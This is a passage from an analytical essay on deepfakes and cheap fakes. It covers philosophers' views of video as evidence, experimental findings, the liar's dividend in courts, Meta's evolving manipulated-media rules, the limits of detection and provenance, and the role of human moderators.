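The King tape was a backstop of this kind. In an account excerpted in LAist's *What It Was Like To Be On The Rodney King Jury*, Dorothy Bailey, the foreman of the Simi Valley jury, wrote that complaints of police brutality had always been a suspected criminal's word against an officer's, but this time the police could not deny the beating. Viewers could see officers hitting a man on the ground without an expert's help. The lawyers argued over whether the blows were justified, which no camera could record. Rini's theory is mainly about learning what happened in front of the camera, and Paris's is about what people will accept a recording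 as proving, so the two conflict less than they seem to.

Habgood-Coote argues that viewers have always relied on other people. He compares a camera to a thermometer, borrowing from the philosopher Sanford Goldberg. Just as anyone who reads a thermometer depends on the people who designed, made and maintained it, anyone who watches a video depends on people following decent standards when they record, edit and present it. Deepfakes break those standards, as do misleading edits and false captions. He concludes that deepfakes make video somewhat less reliable without changing the kind of knowledge it gives.

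He supports this with historical examples. After the Paris Commune fell in 1871, the photographer Eugène Appert sold fake photographs of its crimes, made by pasting communards' heads onto pictures of actors. Late nineteenth-century American newspapers routinely altered their pictures. Press photographers later won the public's trust by committing to accuracy and turning "faker" into an insult. The Acosta case fits this account well, because people exposed the clip by comparing it with a recording from a broadcaster they trusted.

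The history is less reassuring about the present, because professional standards work best on people who could lose their jobs, and an anonymous poster has no job at stake. Habgood-Coote also relied on two premises that are no longer true: deepfakes were crude in 2022, when a fake President Zelensky's head sat off-centre on his neck, and good ones took skill to make. His main argument still holds, but if videos became unreliable enough, viewers could be as badly off as they would be after the change Rini feared.

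### What experiments have found

Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick tested whether a deepfake deceives people or leaves them unsure, and described the results in Good Authority (2020). They used a 2018 BuzzFeed video in which an AI-generated Barack Obama insults Donald Trump in the voice of the actor Jordan Peele. They randomly assigned 2,005 British adults to watch a four-second clip containing an insult, the first 26 seconds, or the whole video, in which Peele appears on a split screen and reveals that it is fake.

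The deceptive clips were no more likely than the full video to convince people that Obama had insulted Trump. But about 36% of those who saw a deceptive clip were unsure whether it was real, compared with 27.5% of those who saw the full video. Unsure viewers also trusted news on social media less, even after Vaccari and Chadwick controlled for their earlier trust in it.

The finding about trust is less secure than the one about uncertainty. Vaccari and Chadwick assigned the clips at random, but they could not assign uncertainty, so something else about the unsure viewers might explain their distrust. Because every group saw at least part of the deepfake, the experiment also cannot show how much doubt the video created compared with no video. More than a quarter of people remained unsure even after watching the explanation.

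Five years later, Ching, Twomey and colleagues (2025), in *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, reviewed 22 studies of how deepfakes affect beliefs, memories and behaviour. Deepfakes could give people false memories, but written misinformation did so about as well. Only six studies compared deepfakes with other formats. Two of those found deepfakes more credible than text, and two found no advantage in credibility. None of the 22 checked whether effects lasted. Ching and colleagues concluded that alarm about deepfakes went far beyond the evidence.

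Deepfakes may still be harmful. The review covered work up to April 2024, and today's fakes are better than the ones people saw in those experiments. The review also found that a deepfake of a politician lowered viewers' opinion of that politician even when they did not find it credible. This supports Paris's point about sexual face-swaps, that a fake can do damage without deceiving anyone.

### The liar's dividend and the courts

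Doubt about video benefits anyone who wants to deny a real recording. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call this benefit the "liar's dividend". For example, a politician caught on camera can say the footage is a deepfake and leave others to prove it is genuine. Paris linked the Acosta clip to Chesney and Citron's work, but in that case the White House did the reverse and presented an altered clip as genuine.

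People do make such accusations. Ching and colleagues cite a study of Twitter posts about the war in Ukraine, which found that the most common form of misinformation involving deepfakes was real footage labelled as fake. This finding doesn't show how many readers believed the labels.

The argument has also reached the courts. The lawyers Ferraro and Gurney recount that a defendant named Doolin, in a case over the 2021 Capitol riot, objected to video evidence, arguing that deepfake technology was "widely available and insidious". He pointed to fakes of Obama and of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House. The government responded by matching details in the disputed video to surveillance and body-camera footage. American courts generally require only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find a recording authentic, and then let the jury decide. Pfefferkorn (2020) argued that these rules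 could cope with deepfakes, but warned that jurors might start to doubt authentic footage.

Guidance on how to interpret video is scarcer. More than 80% of American court cases depend to some degree on video, according to the University of Colorado Boulder's *Deepfakes and AI in the courtroom* (2025), yet state and federal courts lack clear guidelines for using it. The report discusses whether standard jury instructions, expert witnesses or legal training could reduce bias in how people interpret footage. Such measures might have mattered in Simi Valley, where a rule about AI would have changed nothing. Jury instructions may not be enough when a video is fake. *Deepfakes in Court* (2025) cites research suggesting that fabricated evidence can influence people who know it is fake, which is a reason for judges to decide whether a video is authentic before a jury sees it.

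Paris's worry about experts is most convincing on cost. Hiring an expert to examine a suspected deepfake can cost tens of thousands of dollars, according to Law360's *Deepfake Evidence Battles May Exacerbate Justice Inequities*. The federal government could pay for doctors and police experts in the King case, but many people in family court don't even have a lawyer. NAPCO's *The End of Reality?* (2025) asks who would pay to have a photograph of bruises examined in such a case. A parent with a genuine photograph could lose because the other side calls it a deepfake and she can't afford an expert to show that it isn't.

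## Facebook's deepfake ban and public control of technology

Few disputes over fake video reach a court. Social media companies handle far more of them when they decide what to remove, label or leave alone. On 6 January 2020 Facebook announced that it would remove deepfakes that met two conditions, which Owen (2020) set out the next day. Someone had to have used AI to merge, replace or superimpose content so that the result looked authentic, and the editing had to be likely to mislead an average viewer into thinking that a person had said something they didn't.

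The rule exempted parody, satire and videos edited only to omit words or change their order. Someone could therefore cut the word "not" from a politician's sentence without breaking the rule. Because the rule was about speech, it would also have missed a deepfake of someone silently taking a bribe. On 8 January, Facebook's policy chief told a House subcommittee that other rules covered some of these gaps (*Testimony of Monika Bickert*, 2020). A sexual deepfake of a celebrity, for instance, would break the rules on nudity.

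### The Pelosi video

In May 2019, a video of House Speaker Nancy Pelosi that had been slowed down to make her seem drunk went viral. It would have met neither of Facebook's conditions for removal, because its maker had not used AI and Pelosi had said every word. Even a rule that included ordinary editing software would not have covered the video if it still applied only to videos that show people saying words they never said.

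Facebook confirmed the video would stay up, according to Firstpost's *Facebook's decision to remove manipulated videos dismissed by speaker Pelosi* (2020). Pelosi's spokesman replied that the real problem was Facebook's refusal to stop disinformation, not video-editing technology. When another slowed video of her spread that August, Facebook left it up too, according to the Media Manipulation Casebook's *Cheap fake*.

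Facebook left such videos to outside fact-checkers. If they rated a video false, Facebook showed it to fewer people and put a warning over it. Hyperallergic's *Critics Say Facebook's Measures to Limit Manipulated Videos Are Insufficient* quotes the company as saying it didn't remove these videos because people would still find them elsewhere, without the warning. This argument is fair, but it applies equally to the deepfakes Facebook did remove.

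The company, by then called Meta, dropped this distinction in 2024. A user had posted a clip of President Biden exchanging "I Voted" stickers with his granddaughter, in which someone had looped a moment to suggest inappropriate behaviour. As Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025) recounts, the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, agreed that the clip broke no rule because nobody had altered it with AI. The Board advised Meta to cover fakes of any kind, including those that showed false actions, but to label them instead of removing them. Meta accepted, and planned from July to stop removing videos solely under the old policy, according to Mobile World Live's *Meta changes tack on AI generated content removal*. The new policy in effect met Paris's objection to treating AI as the dividing line, but it was also more lenient towards deepfakes.

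### Altered pixels and false captions

Paris called the 2020 ban "a step in the right direction" but suspected that it was mostly public relations. In a statement released by Rutgers University, she described deepfakes as "an overhyped problem Facebook can easily solve" with AI that detects pixel differences between real and doctored videos. She said that such tools missed cheap fakes, which had caused more damage. She mentioned deaths after kidnapping rumours, harassment of women, people of color and LGBTQ people, and loss of confidence in politics.

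A detector of the kind she meant is a machine-learning model trained on many real and fake videos. It learns small differences between them, such as odd blurring where a new face meets the old head, and then estimates how likely a new video is to be fake. If somebody puts a false caption on genuine footage, the detector would correctly find no alteration, because the pixels are still as the camera recorded them. Exposing the false caption requires knowing where the footage came from.

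Paris and Donovan's example was the relabelled video behind kidnapping rumours in rural India. HuffPost India's *Fake WhatsApp Forwards That Led To Maharashtra Lynchings* (2018) reports that at least two misleading clips fed those rumours in 2018. One showed rows of dead children, with a Hindi caption claiming they had been killed for their organs. The children were victims of a nerve gas attack in Syria in 2013.

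The other clip came from a child-safety film made in Karachi. Two men on a motorcycle snatch a boy, and one of them later holds up a sign warning how quickly a kidnapping can happen. Somebody cut the ending, so the scene looked like a real abduction. The Hindu reported that on 1 July 2018, after the clip had spread, villagers in Dhule, Maharashtra, beat five members of a nomadic community to death. According to the South China Morning Post, mob attacks after the video and related rumours killed at least two dozen people.

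Software can help against such clips after a person has identified them. In *Child kidnapping rumours in India being spread with Syria image, Pak video*, BOOM's fact-checkers exposed the Karachi clip by finding the whole film, and a program can then search for copies. Facebook already did this in 2020, although Bickert conceded that "Algorithms cannot fundamentally tell what content is true or false". But the Indian clips spread heavily on WhatsApp, where encryption prevents the company from reading messages.

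The Indian deaths make Paris's claim about damage plausible, at least for physical violence. Nobody has a comparable count of the harm from sexual deepfakes, because many victims keep quiet. Calling deepfakes "overhyped" also fits poorly with her own work on those victims, although she was probably thinking of the alarm about elections.

### Was detection easy?

Facebook's detection contest, which ended five months after the ban, was an early test of Paris's confidence. Entrants received 115,000 deepfake videos and submitted more than 35,000 models. The winning model scored 82.56% on the public data but only 65.18% on unseen videos, according to Jacobsen (2024) in *Deepfakes and the promise of algorithmic detectability*. If half the unseen videos were fake, guessing would have scored about 50%. Facebook's researchers concluded that detection was "still very much an unsolved problem".

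Even a much better detector would have trouble on a large platform, because most videos are genuine. Suppose that one video in a thousand is a deepfake, and that a detector catches 90% of deepfakes but wrongly flags 5% of genuine videos. In a million videos, it would catch 900 of the 1,000 fakes but also flag 49,950 genuine ones, so fewer than 2% of the flagged videos would be fake. These rates are invented, but they show why a platform might hesitate to remove everything a detector flags.

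By 2025, deepfake detectors were helping fact-checkers. That June, a video circulated in India in which the actor Shah Rukh Khan appeared to promote an investment app. Fact-checkers at Factly, in Hyderabad, ran it through several AI tools and found that the voices were fabricated. But *Inside India's Attempt to Tame Deepfakes* (Shaikh, 2025) reports that such tools do not work consistently across languages. Speakers of poorly covered languages would then get less protection.

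Facebook itself is the hardest case for Paris's prediction. Six years after she called the problem easy, Meta could automatically apply its "AI Info" label only to still images, by reading metadata that AI tools had attached to them, according to the Oversight Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026). For video and audio, it relied on users to disclose their use of AI. The Board urged Meta to invest in stronger detection. Paris's prediction was about Facebook, so this evidence bears on it directly, but it shows less about what the best detectors can do, since a company may choose not to use a tool.

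Her word "overhyped" held up for longer. During India's 2024 election, Kiran Garimella, who studies WhatsApp at Rutgers, estimated that "Maybe 1%" of the content his team had seen was AI-generated. BusinessWorld's *‘Cheapfakes’, not deepfakes, spread election lies in India* reported that most of the fakes were edited or mislabelled footage. A year later, three AI-generated videos of the war between Israel and Iran together drew more than 100 million views. The Indian fact-checking site Alt News described 2025 as the year when fact-checkers there finally confronted AI fakes directly. Deepfakes are no longer a minor part of the problem, and cheap fakes continue too.

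### Privacy, scale and moderators

In her 2018 Philadelphia talk, Paris was concerned less with whether technical fixes work than with their consequences. She argued that people would have to give up privacy to take part in a system that verifies everything. She expected the powerful to use the extra data, and pointed to surveillance and to the software that welfare systems use on vulnerable people. Her later confidence in detectors is consistent with this, because a pixel detector needs only the video, whereas universal verification requires information about who made it, when and where.

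Provenance records raise her concern more directly. Under the main standard, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a camera or AI tool attaches a record of the file's origin, and editing software can add later changes to that record. If the Syrian footage had carried an intact record of its date and place, anyone who checked could have seen that the Hindi caption was false, which a pixel detector could not have shown. But the same details could help the police find someone who had filmed them beating a protester. People can leave such details out, but the record then proves less, and if records become common, viewers may distrust footage without one.

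Paris also argued that social media's reach "was never inevitable". She wrote that companies had grown through their own decisions, and that when disinformation spread quickly, the platforms were working as their owners intended. From the late 1960s to the early 2000s, she wrote, communities of human moderators weighed the social harms and benefits of what people posted online. Companies had since got rid of many moderators, and the rest were badly paid and worked in terrible conditions. She proposed valuing moderators more as a "partial answer" to fakes.

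Paris's points about scale and moderators depend on each other. Bickert testified that people shared hundreds of millions of pieces of content on Facebook every week. Spending one minute on each of 300 million posts a week would take about 125,000 full-time moderators. Software can reduce the load by choosing which posts a person sees, but moderation then depends heavily on those choices. A smaller platform could rely more on human judgment.

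Paris said less about how to achieve any of this. She suggested that journalists show companies how disinformation could hurt their profits. When an audience member raised Tumblr's new ban on pornography, she said she did not know the details but guessed that Tumblr had found a blanket ban cheaper than consulting experts or the people affected.

Paris refers to "reconfiguring the public's agency over technical systems" in her 2021 abstract. Judging by her talk, this could mean giving people a say in what data a platform collects, how large it grows and who moderates it. But she does not list her suggestions in the abstract, and she may have proposed different remedies in the article, which came three years after the talk.

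### Help now or reform later

Waiting for structural reform hurts people who need to prove something today. Factly could not wait for social media to be redesigned before answering a fraudulent advert. Provenance could also help some of the people Paris worries about most, such as the parent who cannot afford an expert to defend her photograph of bruises. If her phone supports it, she could record the picture's origin at no extra cost.

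This is a good argument against rejecting technical tools, but Paris does not reject them. In 2019 she and Donovan called for combining technical and social solutions. Yousefi, Conover and colleagues (2026), in *Deepfakes, Democracy, and the Ethics of Synthetic Media*, judge that relying solely on detection, moderation or transparency is not enough. Moderation is Paris's preferred remedy, so their judgment also counts against leaning too heavily on it.

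Jacobsen and Simpson (2023), in *The tensions of deepfakes*, doubt that detection could solve the problem even if it worked well. They argue that no image has ever been objective, because someone always chose the equipment, the viewpoint and the subject. A tool that sorts images into real and fake therefore implies a clearer boundary than there is. They also argue that building these tools strengthens the position of companies such as Facebook and Google as "arbiters of recognisability", with the power to decide what counts as a deepfake.

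Their argument about objectivity goes too far if it implies that "Did AI generate this?" has no answer. The question usually has one, but it may not tell people what they want to know. In June 2025 Israel's foreign minister shared a video of an attack on Evin Prison in Tehran. Forensic analysts later judged the video probably AI-generated, but Israel had in fact attacked the prison. A detector could have exposed the video, but a viewer who concluded that the attack never happened would have been wrong.

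The argument about power is stronger. A detector gives a probability, and somebody has to choose the score at which the platform acts. If the company sets that score low, it will label more genuine footage as fake, perhaps including a bystander's video of police violence, and if it sets the score high, it will miss more fakes. Better detectors make this trade-off less severe but do not remove it. Jacobsen and Simpson still want people to detect deepfakes, but they question who defines the terms. They share Paris's concern about who holds this power, but not her 2020 view that detection was the easy part.

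### Rules and public influence in 2026

The Oversight Board's 2026 decision shows how Meta's rules work in practice. On 15 June 2025, two days into the war between Israel and Iran, a Facebook page that claimed to be a news source posted an AI-generated video of ruined buildings, supposedly live from Haifa. The person who posted it was in the Philippines, and the video received more than 700,000 views.

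Six users reported the video, but Meta's automated systems did not send it to a human reviewer. Another program put it in the fact-checkers' queue the same day, but they never got to it. The news agency AFP had already exposed a very similar video on TikTok, but Meta applies a fact-check rating only to identical or nearly identical copies. Meta's own staff looked at the post only after the Board had chosen the case, and they decided it was too late for a label to matter. When the Board asked about the people behind the page, Meta investigated and disabled three accounts, which removed the page and the video.

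Users had reported the video, commenters had called it AI-generated and one of Meta's own programs had flagged it, but the company lacked people to act on these warnings. This supports Paris's case for human moderators, though better detection might have got the video labelled sooner.

Meta also has a "High Risk" label for altered content that could seriously deceive the public on an important matter, and a "High Risk AI" version. Only its in-house policy teams can apply them. The Board ruled that the Haifa video should have carried the AI version and told Meta to use these labels far more often. Some members also wanted Meta to stop recommending such posts or show them to fewer people. Labels alone may do little. Meta reported that Facebook displayed the "AI Info" label more than 380 billion times in 29 days of October 2024, and that users clicked on it or otherwise responded about once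 per 15,000 displays.

Use of provenance records is patchy. The Board was concerned by reports that Meta applied the C2PA standard inconsistently even to pictures and videos from its own AI tools. It recommended that Meta attach the records when those tools create a picture or video and make them easy for users to see.

Affected groups have some influence over these rules, but Meta sets them. Facebook consulted more than 50 outside experts while developing its policies on manipulated media, and the human-rights organization WITNESS helped with the detection contest. Local partners can warn Meta about dangerous rumours, and users can appeal to the Board, as one did over the Haifa video.

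In January 2025 Meta announced that it would replace professional fact-checking in the United States with Community Notes, which gives ordinary users a more direct role by letting them write corrections to one another's posts. X already had such a system, but it performed poorly in India's 2024 election, when many notes never appeared because other contributors disagreed with them. Context found a mislabelled video on X in which an opposition leader seemed to promise Hindus' wealth to Muslims. Fact-checkers had already debunked the video, but it had 43,000 views and no note.
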